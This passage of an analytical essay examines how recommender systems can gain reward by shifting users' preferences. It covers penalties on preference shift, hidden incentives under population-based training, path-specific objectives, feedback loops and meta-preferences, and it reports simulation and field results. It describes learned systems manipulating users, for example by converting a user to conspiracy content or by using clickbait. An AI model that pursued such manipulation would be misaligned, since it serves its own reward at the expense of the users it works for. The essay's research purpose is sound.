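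In the voting form, an item's combined score is its value to a single imaginary user whose preferences are the weighted average of the three, because the values are dot products. For the reader above, that average is about (0.47, 0.80). The sensational story scores 0.80, the dry one 0.47, and a mixed piece at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.92, so the penalised recommender would show the mixed piece, whereas an engagement recommender would show the sensational story. The reader now gets 1 from the sensational story and 0.8 from the mixed piece, so even after her tastes have changed, the penalty continues to give her an item she values less.

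The sum of λ₁ and λ₂ also has a natural limit of 1, at which her current preferences have no weight. If each is 0.6, her current preferences have a weight of −0.2, and the objective rewards the recommender for finding things that she dislikes.

The vote can remove the incentive to convert Bob. If his starting preferences get a weight of λ and his current ones get the rest, each exposure to conspiracy theories after his conversion scores 100(1 − λ) − 100λ, or 100 − 200λ. Leaving the original Bob alone scores 10 a step. When λ is at least 0.45, the converted Bob never scores higher than the original, so the system gains nothing by converting him, however long the horizon. This is better than shortening the horizon, which would make the recommender worse at everything that takes patience. But Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the same weight also removes the incentive to get her off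 the couch.

The vote also depends on a common scale for the different versions of a person, an assumption the economists disagreed about. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation by giving every preference vector a length of 1. On a real platform, a version of the user with stronger feelings would have a larger vote unless someone decided how to rescale the preferences.

### Simulated users who drift towards convenient tastes

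In the experiment, simulated users' tastes and items are both directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposite directions. The users' tastes start around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

The rule by which their tastes change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When a person considers a new worldview, she judges the life ahead of her partly by the worldview she has and partly by the one she would have. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the balance. In the recommender simulation, the value of adopting new preferences is

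w × (value of the expected items by current preferences) + (1 − w) × (value by the new ones)

and w is 0.9, so these users mostly judge by the tastes they already have. For example, suppose the reader at (0.8, 0.6) expects to see nothing but sensational stories. Keeping her preferences is worth 0.60 to her, and adopting (0, 1) is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. That is a small pull, but she feels it at every step.

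In their appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that a naive person, who wrongly expects to keep each worldview she adopts, never cycles back to an action she has left. Each new action scores higher under the worldview best suited to it than the previous action did under the worldview best suited to that one. Her case differs from that of the woman who halved her music and documentaries through steps she approved of. The proof does not show that the naive person ends up better off, because each pairing of action and worldview is judged by its own worldview.

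Carroll and colleagues add the recommender to this theory by having it shape the user's expectations. After each slate, the user expects future slates to exaggerate its mix, with each kind of item appearing in proportion to the cube of its current share. If two thirds of a slate is sensational and one third is dry, the cubes are in the ratio 8 to 1, so she expects 89% of what follows to be sensational. A recommender can therefore make a new taste look convenient by showing more items that suit it.

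The recommender gains by moving users' preferences from 130° to 270°, because users choose most reliably near 270°, where β is 4. Near 80°, β is only 1.

### What the penalty changed

The data set has 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, of which 7,500 serve for training the user models and 2,500 for checking them. In the first experiment, though, Carroll and colleagues let the recommenders train directly on the simulated users and calculated the scores from the true rules of the simulation. This separates the question of whether the penalty works from the question of whether anyone could estimate it. The results are averages over 1,000 trajectories:

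| Choices scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

(The sums differ from the column totals by 0.01 or 0.02, presumably because of rounding.)

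Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement and does worst by both baselines. It drives users far from their starting tastes and concentrates them in one region. The myopic recommender does the same to a lesser degree. The negative scores come from the angles between items and tastes. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose tastes have moved there, but −0.77 to the same user with tastes at 130°. It is worth −0.98 if her tastes have drifted to 80°, roughly where random recommendations tend to take these users.

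With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender keeps users much closer to both baselines and gets the highest sum. The high sum is weak evidence by itself, because this recommender was trained to maximise it. The result does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a policy that keeps users closer to the baselines. Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider it slight. Engagement is only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic recommender, and the value of users' choices, judged by their starting preferences, is three times as high.

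The true downside could be greater, because these users have to pick something from every slate, whereas real people can close a feed they find dull. Carroll and colleagues note that one could add the option of choosing nothing.

The penalised long-horizon recommender also earned the bonus described earlier. On average, its users' choices were worth 6.21 by their starting preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they had when they chose, so their distance from the start was −0.93. How good this result looks depends on giving the three scores equal weight, which is a choice about whose view should count.

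The myopic recommender got more engagement with the penalty than without it, 6.20 against 5.71. This gain may well be an accident of the simulation, because a myopic recommender pursues the penalised score only one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting behaviour somewhat arbitrary. The result therefore may not show that a penalty can be added without reducing engagement.

### When the company has to estimate preferences

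A real company does not know the true rules by which its users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon experiment using the learned user models to train the recommenders, to estimate the recommenders' scores, or both.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
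| Unpenalised, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommender trained without interacting with the simulated users scored 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 scored by the one trained with them. The estimated scores are also well above those of the unpenalised recommenders for both penalised ones, though they reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, whose true scores are close. The estimates may be accurate enough for a company choosing between a penalised and an unpenalised recommender.

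The errors matter more if the company wants to know whether a recommender is acceptable at all. The estimates are fairly accurate for the penalised recommenders but much too favourable to the unpenalised ones. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated value under the random-recommendation baseline was 1.48, and the true value was −1.83. A company that required a sum of at least 7 would have approved this recommender, although its true sum was less than half that.

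The training data probably also helped the method. Half of the trajectories came from a recommender that showed the random slate 80% of the time, because Carroll and colleagues wanted to represent a case in which the baseline resembles policies a company has already used. Commercial platforms seldom show people random content, so most would have to run a separate trial to estimate this baseline well.

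The study observed no recommender system that real people use, although CITRIS, a University of California research centre, summarises it as revealing that certain recommender systems try to manipulate their users. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real users, whose tastes also change through their beliefs about the world and who might require much more data to model. They also point out that "preferences" in the paper means whatever explains a person's behaviour at a given moment, which may miss what the person wants in the long run. Under this definition, someone who has meant for years to read more novels but watches short videos every evening has a starting preference for short videos.

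### Holding users at their starting point

Penalising shifts away from people's starting preferences protects them from manipulation partly by making it harder for their preferences to change at all. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say that nobody should want a system that actively keeps preferences static. Another paper from the same year shows more clearly what such a system would involve, because it makes stationary preferences the whole objective.

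Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel about it. In the notation used here,

u_{t+1} ∝ u_t + η(u_t · x_t)x_t

where η is the user's sensitivity and the result is rescaled to length 1. Take the reader at (0.8, 0.6), set η to 0.5 and show her purely sensational stories. Their value to her is 0.6 at first, 0.75 after one story and 0.98 after five.

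Under this rule, a recommender can easily score well on engagement. It only has to find one item that the user likes a little and show it to her forever. However long this reader stays, its total score falls less than 1 point short of what a perfect score at every step would give. It doesn't need to find out that she preferred dry journalism, because showing her the same item repeatedly changes her preferences. Dean and Morgenstern call the result across many users "mode collapse", in which everyone whose tastes were near an item ends up with tastes that match it exactly, and the variety among them disappears.

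They then replace the engagement score with u_t · u_0, which is highest when a user's preferences haven't moved. The obvious policy of always showing her the single item closest to her starting preferences fails, because her preferences converge on that item and stay a small distance from where they began. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to time.

A random mixture of items can do better. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, so her preferences are (0.71, 0.71), and the service has a jazz track with some folk in it, (0.8, 0.6), and a folk track with some jazz in it, (0.6, 0.8). Playing only one of them would move her preferences towards it, but playing each half the time keeps them close to where they began. If she drifts towards jazz, the two tracks on average pull her back towards the middle. She also enjoys both tracks, which are each worth 0.99 to her.

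The mixture has to meet a condition, however. Let α_i be the probability of showing item x_i, and define the matrix

Σ = Σ_i α_i x_i x_iᵀ

The listener's starting preferences must be the dominant eigenvector of this matrix, the direction that the mixture reinforces most. The two blended tracks reinforce her starting direction with a strength of 0.98 and the direction at right angles to it with a strength of 0.02. If the service had only pure jazz and pure folk, both strengths would be 0.5. In that case, nothing would bring her back on average once she had drifted, because whichever style she had come to prefer would also affect her more strongly.

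When the condition holds, Dean and Morgenstern show that with high probability her preferences converge to the starting point, and the total loss grows only with the logarithm of time. Their proof assumes that people become less sensitive to each recommendation as time passes, and that the recommender knows her starting preferences. They prove that her reactions to a sufficiently varied set of items could in principle reveal those starting preferences, even though each item also changes her preferences. They leave the realistic case of noisy reactions to later work.

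The result is useful because it shows that variety alone can sometimes do what a penalty is meant to do, while reducing enjoyment only slightly. But it doesn't make the goal more attractive. A recommender gets a perfect score if its user has exactly the same tastes at forty as at twenty, and the model leaves out any change she would have undergone on her own.

### Random recommendations also move people

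Natural preference shift is meant to solve this problem by allowing for the changes that would have happened anyway. But random recommendations also change preferences. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, they moved users' preferences away from 130° and towards 80°. The paper doesn't give, or claim to give, any reason to think that 80° is better than 130°.

On a real platform, the effect would depend on the catalogue. If three quarters of the news stories that people upload are sensational, three quarters of a random feed will be too. The "natural" reader is then someone who has been shown mostly sensational news for months, and a recommender that kept her interested in dry journalism would be penalised for departing from this baseline. Recommenders also influence the catalogue, since people upload the kinds of stories that have done well before.

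A theoretical result also counts against treating random recommendations as a neutral standard. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule for changing tastes from Hązła and colleagues (2019), who studied a population in which everyone sees the same content. Dean and Morgenstern report that this population almost surely becomes polarised eventually, even when the content is chosen at random. If real people behaved like this, the baseline would be a polarised public, and the penalty would discourage a recommender from keeping anyone moderate.

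Another possible baseline is the opinion a person would return to if she stopped using the platform. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives each user such an "innate opinion" and lets her respond to the recommender by clicking less. If she gradually stops using the platform, her opinion drifts back to the innate one, but in the long run she gets nothing from the service. If she instead adjusts her clicking to keep the drift within a limit she has chosen, she can go on using the platform at a moderate rate. In effect she applies a penalty of her own choosing, which expresses a preference about how her preferences may change. But she has to notice the drift, and people whose tastes change gradually often don't.

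### Hedging against a wrong answer

Both baselines can penalise welcome changes, but not always the same ones. The starting baseline penalises the hip-hop listener's new taste, but random recommendations in 1978 might also have taught her to like hip-hop, in which case the natural baseline would not penalise it.

Carroll and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their reply. They agree that each measure alone captures value poorly, and that their list of safe shifts will leave out many harmless ones. They describe the weighted sum as a hedge, because a recommender that does reasonably well by several imperfect standards is less likely to be doing something terrible. They also say that current systems treat shifts as neutral, and that the penalty makes explicit that they should not.

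The second point is correct. A company that leaves shifts out of its objective has still given them a weight, zero, and it should be able to defend that choice. But this is no reason to think that every shift should be penalised. The formula can penalise a shift the user is glad of as heavily as one she would hate.

Hedging protects best when the standards fail in different directions. The three standards here are the preferences of the user's current self, her former self and a self shaped by chance, and none of them reflects any thought about whether the change was good. If one were replaced by her preferences after careful reflection, it could count in favour of a good change that the other two counted against. By 2024 Carroll and colleagues were more doubtful that any formula would solve the problem. They compared eight objectives for systems that can influence what people want, and concluded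 that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

Carroll and colleagues propose both measuring the distance from the baseline and training on it as a penalty, but these objections apply much more strongly to training. When the distance is only used to flag shifts for review, some employees may spend an afternoon investigating a false alarm, but they can find out that users have taken up jazz and are happy with it. If the system is trained to reduce the distance, the same mistake makes jazz harder for everyone to find, and no one investigates.

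### Evidence since 2022

There seems to be no published test of this penalty on real users. The nearest later work takes a similar approach but penalises something easier to define. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies that trade off clicks against the consumption of harmful content, in a model where recommendations change users' interests. In a simulation of film recommendation that started from real data, these policies beat the alternatives at getting clicks and limiting harm together. This is some evidence that planning for changing tastes helps. But someone first has to label the harmful content, which is much of what Carroll and colleagues were trying to avoid.

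A field experiment suggests why a live test of the penalty would be difficult. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender kept learning from the behaviour the campaign produced, and the platform became more engaging, an effect that was lasting and unintended. A shift penalty would also change what people click on, and therefore the data the company uses to estimate their preferences and calculate the next penalty. A trial of a few weeks could easily miss this, so the company would have to follow its users for long enough to see what the recommender had learned from them.

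## The case for removing the incentive to shift preferences

A company that penalises preference shifts has to decide how large the penalty should be, and the penalty is the same for a new taste for jazz as for a new taste for conspiracy theories. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call it an "unenviable task" to write down which preferences users ought to have. They would avoid such decisions by building the system so that it has no systematic incentive to influence those preferences in any direction.

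Removing the incentive to shift preferences is roughly like paying a doctor a fixed salary instead of a fee for each prescription. The doctor no longer has a financial reason to prescribe too much, and nobody has to work out which prescriptions were improper. She may still prescribe too much out of habit, though.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive to change preferences is often better, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments, and nobody should want to prevent that. A shift penalty gives the system an incentive to preserve preferences.

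### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues consider a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call the second auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a system causes in the data it receives. The shift need not involve a change in anyone's tastes. If some kinds of people are hard to predict, the system can also raise its score by driving them off the platform.

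An incentive to change users' preferences exists whenever doing so would raise the score, but a learning algorithm may never act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic recommender's incentive to change users usually stays hidden because the benefit arrives later. The researchers worry that engineers could accidentally reveal the incentive by changing the training method but not the score.

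To check for this they built what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. In one of them, an agent plays a game against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Cooperating is therefore like giving up clicks today to change a user so that they click more tomorrow. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

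Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but the populations often learned to cooperate, especially large populations with frequent copying. Copying favours learners with high scores, and a learner's score depends partly on what it did in earlier rounds.

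This happened even when the copying followed every round, so a longer evaluation period can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues think correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, which makes cooperation look profitable. They got a myopic version of Q-learning to fail in 10 of 30 runs without any population, apparently for this reason, though only after giving it a favourable starting point.

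The finding is relevant to any company that compares recommenders by trial. Suppose a company gives each of several myopic recommenders its own group of users for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. A recommender that happened to make its users more predictable in the first week would have an advantage for the remaining three weeks. The company would therefore be selecting for effects over the whole month, even though none of the recommenders was designed to optimize over a long horizon.

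### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then bears the loss itself, while the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since the copying step compares learners with one another, cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage.

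In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The company with the month-long trial could do the equivalent by reassigning users among the recommenders every day.

They then tried it on a simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten article topics. At each step, one user arrives and the recommender chooses an article for the top position. Her type's interest in that article's topic then rises, and her type becomes more likely to return, in proportion to how much it liked the topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

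With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually made up almost the whole audience. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment can only show that the training method increases them. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift above about 60% accuracy and less below it, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

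Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation. It made no significant difference to the shifts when combined with population-based training, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. In the unit test, all copies of the game stay identical, but the simulated audiences start out identical and then diverge. A recommender that has learned one audience is therefore repeatedly swapped to others it suits badly. Real groups of users would probably diverge too.

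### Scoring the system as if preferences had not moved

Farquhar and colleagues change the score itself. What a recommender shows can affect clicks by two routes:

what the system shows → clicks

what the system shows → the user's preferences → clicks

A recommender's proper job is to get clicks directly, by showing people things they already like. It can also get clicks by changing what people like, which gives it an incentive to shift their preferences. A path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that occur through causal paths its designers approve.

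Let C(a, p) be the clicks that follow from action a if the user's preferences are p. Let P(a) be the preferences she would have after that action, and P(ā) those she would have after some default action ā. Then

ordinary score = C(a, P(a))

path-specific score = C(a, P(ā))

Because P(ā) doesn't depend on what the system does, the system can't raise its score by changing the user's preferences. For example, if the default is to leave Bob alone, three exposures to conspiracy theories score −300 instead of +100, because the calculation uses the ratings Bob would give if his preferences had never changed. Leaving him alone scores 30. A longer horizon widens the gap, so Theorem 1's result, that influencing the user scores higher when the horizon is long enough, no longer applies.

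Carey and colleagues suggested a simple version in 2020, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They note that the model must not learn how opinions change, and that one way to ensure this is to train it on people who have each seen only one post.

The designers still have to choose a default, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three. The designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences where they are. The first and last resemble the baselines used for the penalty, but the path-specific objective differs from the penalised one even when the penalty is heavy enough to leave only a user's starting preferences in the score. The penalised objective scores the choices that the changed user makes, so the system can gain by changing what she picks.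 The path-specific objective uses a prediction of what an unchanged user would have picked, which removes that incentive too.

### A person in the way

A toy example in the paper shows how such an agent behaves when something changes for reasons other than its own plans. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river.

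An ordinary agent barges him and collects 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were going to stay where he is, so the short path looks blocked and it takes the long one. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short path. (A kinder agent would presumably fish him out, which the example doesn't cover.)

Freezing a user's preferences at the moment of each decision is quite attractive for a recommender. If a friend teaches a user to love jazz, the system will start playing her jazz, without the continuing penalty it would incur if it were penalized for departing from her starting preferences. But if Bob's brother converts him to conspiracy theories, the system will also keep recommending those.

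The objective also gives the system no credit for changes that people would be glad of. A personal trainer with this objective would not try to get Diana off the couch. A music service gets no credit for the pleasure a disco fan will take in hip-hop once she has learned to like it, so it has no reason to play her the first few tracks. This is a drawback of avoiding the question of which shifts are good, and it would defeat the purpose of an educational app or a personal trainer.

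### What happened to drift and loyalty

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the same news simulation by changing the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it wrong to try to change what people like and fine to earn their loyalty with good service.

Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under the ordinary score, but they kept drifting. The three defaults did about equally well, though the one that simulated a random recommender did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed as quickly as before, as intended. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted further.

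Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. They drift faster when they see the same topic repeatedly, which happens once a recommender has learned what they like. So in this simulation, a recommender changes users more just by getting better at learning their preferences.

The case for leaving loyalty unprotected is less clear. In the original experiment, changes in loyalty usually left the platform with one type of user. A recommender that gets no reward for changing people's tastes can still gain by keeping the people who are easy to please and losing the rest. Loyalty might also be a habit that a user regrets. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision, so their method still requires a value judgement, but at an earlier stage. Carey and colleagues add that if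 an unprotected variable closely tracks a protected one, an incentive to control the first can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the second.

The score is also hard to calculate. No experiment can show someone thirty sensational stories while leaving her tastes as if she had seen none. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A company would have to simulate its users, using assumptions it couldn't fully test.

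### Whether a short horizon is enough

Making the recommender myopic would be much simpler, since the system would then have no incentive to make a user more profitable in a month. It would also avoid the need to model anyone's preferences under a default. But the system would still have an incentive to use some forms of influence, because they increase its reward immediately.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example, because it raises engagement at once and the loss of trust comes later. Some invented numbers show the effect:

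| | Honest headline | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| User trusts the platform | 5 | 8 |
| User has lost trust | 2 | 3 |

If one piece of clickbait destroys her trust for good, a myopic recommender, which looks only one step ahead, gets 8 from the first step and 3 from each later one, or 95 over 30 steps. Honest headlines would have earned 150. A recommender that looks two steps ahead does better, because an honest headline followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait twice earns only 11. It shows the honest headline, then plans again at the next step and makes the same choice, so it never shows the clickbait. In this case, lengthening the horizon removes the harmful policy.

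Researchers had given conflicting advice about horizon length, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile it by separating three effects. First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten slates to draw someone into a conspiracy community, a system that trains on nine-step runs can't learn to do it. Second, a longer horizon gives influence more time to make up for its initial losses, which is why converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step. Third, it reveals delayed losses, such as the lost trust. The first two effects favour short horizons and the third favours long ones, and a given kind of influence may show any combination of the three.

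A horizon of two steps would avoid both the clickbait and Bob's conversion, but only because of the numbers in these examples. No company knows the equivalent numbers for its users. A company may not even know its recommender's real horizon, since population-based training gave the myopic learners a longer one without anyone changing their objective.

A myopic recommender can also change users' preferences without gaining anything from it, since seeing more of what they like can make them like it more. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 paper that argues for a penalty, raises this objection to keeping systems myopic.

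### Feedback loops without a plan

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, work out how far such a process can go. They track a number μ_t(a), the user's interest in item a at time t, and call her interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. (The same results hold on a scale with fixed ends, where degeneracy means approaching one of the ends.)

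They distinguish a weak form, in which her interest eventually passes any given limit but may come back, from a strong form, in which it eventually passes any given limit and stays beyond it. For the weak form, it is enough that the system never stops showing her the item and that her interest always has a chance of rising further when it is above some level and of falling further when it is below that level. An interest that rose or fell by one point on each toss of a coin would meet these conditions, so the weak form is not very alarming on its own.

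The strong form also assumes that people's strong interest keeps growing on average, that their strong dislike keeps deepening, and that neither changes by more than a fixed amount at a time. The music listener in Samsun Knight's model would not satisfy this assumption, because she gets sick of a style once she has heard too much of it.

Their simulation is based on this assumption and compares five recommenders. Each shows a user five items from a pool of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item changes her interest in it by a fixed amount between −0.01 and 0.01, and ignoring it changes her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction.

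The recommender that always chose the items with the most power to change the user's interests shifted them fastest by far, and this strategy also maximises her clicks in the long run. A recommender that knew her current interests perfectly and showed her top five items was second fastest. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to discover her interests, were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. All except the random recommender soon concentrated her interests on five items.

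This ranking gives some support to both sides. The recommender with the strongest incentive to change her preferences changed them fastest, so removing that incentive should help. But the second-fastest recommender did not plan ahead. Its only advantage was accuracy, which companies spend heavily to improve.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. For example, a system that shows five items a step, and may show each one at most ten times, needs a new item every two steps. A large supply isn't enough alone, because the two recommenders with perfect knowledge kept showing old favourites however fast the pool grew.

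The remedy works best if users' tastes are for particular items. But Jiang and colleagues also let an "item" stand for a whole category, and a platform can't create new categories as quickly as it can add individual items. If a user's taste for sensational news is growing, new sensational stories will reinforce it as well as the old ones did.

### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise the earlier model on similar grounds. That model treats each item separately, whereas real recommenders predict that someone who likes one item will like others with the same features. Kalimeris and colleagues therefore study a system that scores each item x with the dot product û_t · x, where û_t is the system's current *estimate* of the user's preferences. The system is more likely to show items with higher scores,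 and it corrects its estimate after each response.

The main assumption is that users respond slightly more strongly than the system expects. They like items with positive scores more often than predicted and items with negative scores less often. The gap between the predicted and true chances closes as a user's opinion becomes firm. With a sensitivity in the middle of the tested range, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of a positive response and a true chance of about 79%. At −0.5, the predicted chance is 38% and the true chance is about 21%. When the system corrects its estimate, the user's responses move further in the same direction.

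They ask whether this ever settles at a fixed point, an estimate that produces no further correction on average. On average, each update has the form

û_{t+1} = û_t + Σ_x c_x (û_t · x) x

where every c_x is positive. This is close to the rule that Dean and Morgenstern use for changing tastes, except that they rescale the result to a fixed length. Here the length can grow, and it always does. The dot product of û_t with the correction is Σ_x c_x (û_t · x)², which is positive unless the estimate scores every item at zero. If the catalogue varies in every feature, only û = 0 does that. So there is one fixed point, at which the system predicts that she is equally likely to like or dislike everything, and any other starting estimate moves further from zero at every step. Facebook, where three of the researchers worked, summarised the result as showing that no fixed point exists, which is slightly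 too strong.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about people. Kalimeris and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the size of the effect depends on how sensitive the user is. Their simulations add some information about where the process leads. Even when only 0.1% of items were of a problematic type, a user who initially leaned towards that type became steadily more likely to see it, because ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led the user towards them.

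One proposed mitigation is to make the system correct its estimate more slowly. This kept recommendations more varied in the simulations, but the growth result holds for any learning rate, so slower correction can only delay the amplification. The other is to remove some types of content, or to show less of that content to the users who see the most of it.

They tested a version of this on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people when more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For half of those people, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Each group had about 37,000 people. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less and less of this content, and its overall likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

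This result is encouraging for a company that fears losing engagement. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the experiment measured what people saw and did, and people may have disliked the videos from the start. The intervention also relied on a classifier for borderline nudity and on a decision that some users were seeing too much of it. Removing the incentive was meant to make that sort of judgement unnecessary.

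### Shifts that need a motive and shifts that don't

Some shifts happen only because a system gains from them. For example, the Q-learning recommender showed left-wing users right-wing posts that increased its reward only by making those users more partisan. A path-specific score would have valued such a post at its 10% chance of a click, against 40% for a left-wing one, so the recommender would have had no incentive to show it. Converting Bob is a similar case. If this kind of manipulation is the main danger, removing the incentive addresses it directly, and people remain free to change for other reasons.

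Other shifts can happen without any incentive, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows users similar content. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they also say that stability is hard to prove. They give the example of a user who is most interested in content that happens to be radicalising. A recommender with no incentive to change her could still radicalise her by choosing the content that interests her most at each step.

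In that case the path-specific score doesn't limit how far her preferences shift. If the score holds her preferences fixed at their current state for each decision, the system chooses each item based on the shifts so far, so small shifts can accumulate. If the score holds her initial preferences fixed permanently, the recommendations will stop following the shifts, but they will be based on preferences she may no longer have.

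A company could also review large shifts in users' preferences away from a baseline, as a further limit. But neither removing the system's incentive to shift preferences nor measuring the size of a shift would distinguish a woman who is becoming radicalised from one who has fallen in love with jazz. The company could learn something about the difference by asking them.

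## The case for judging each shift by whether the user endorses it

Asking people what they think of a change in their tastes can distinguish cases that look the same from outside. One listener comes to love jazz after a few months on a music service. She is glad of the change, and she doesn't mind when she learns that the service kept adding jazz to her playlists to see whether she would like it. A man on another app finds that he now needs to argue with strangers every morning. He wishes he didn't, and he would be furious to learn that the system chose the posts it showed him because they kept him arguing.

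The remaining approach is to count a shift in preferences as a cost or a benefit only after establishing whether the user approves of both the shift and how it came about.

### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that some users like the shifts that a recommender causes. They conclude that neither the penalty of Carroll and colleagues nor the causal method of Farquhar and colleagues is enough, because a system also has to learn what people think of their own preferences. They sort the possibilities like this:

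| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

This helps distinguish Bob from Diana, whose ratings were identical. Before the system acts, both rate its action at −100, but the ratings don't show how they feel about their own dislikes. Diana may well be annoyed with herself for never wanting to exercise, which would make hers a guilty hatred, while Bob is presumably content to dislike conspiracy theories.

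A person may not want to lose a guilty pleasure, so Ashton and Franklin separately consider preferences about one's future preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender can wrong someone like him by changing his tastes against his wishes or by keeping him from a change he wants. Neither penalizing preference changes nor removing the incentive to cause them addresses the second wrong.

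People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences. Someone may be happy with her new politics and still object to having acquired them from a feed that hid the other side's best arguments.

Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy. However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong preference. A woman who loves soap operas and is faintly embarrassed about it should probably still be shown them. Franklin and colleagues also note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts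 of their lives. Designers who defer to a user's calm, well-informed judgement are therefore making a choice that she might not make herself.

### Longer sessions that users would rather not have had

The strongest reason to want a signal other than engagement is that people often keep doing things they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who refills the empty bowl may not be helping his guest, although refilling an empty salad bowl would be fine.

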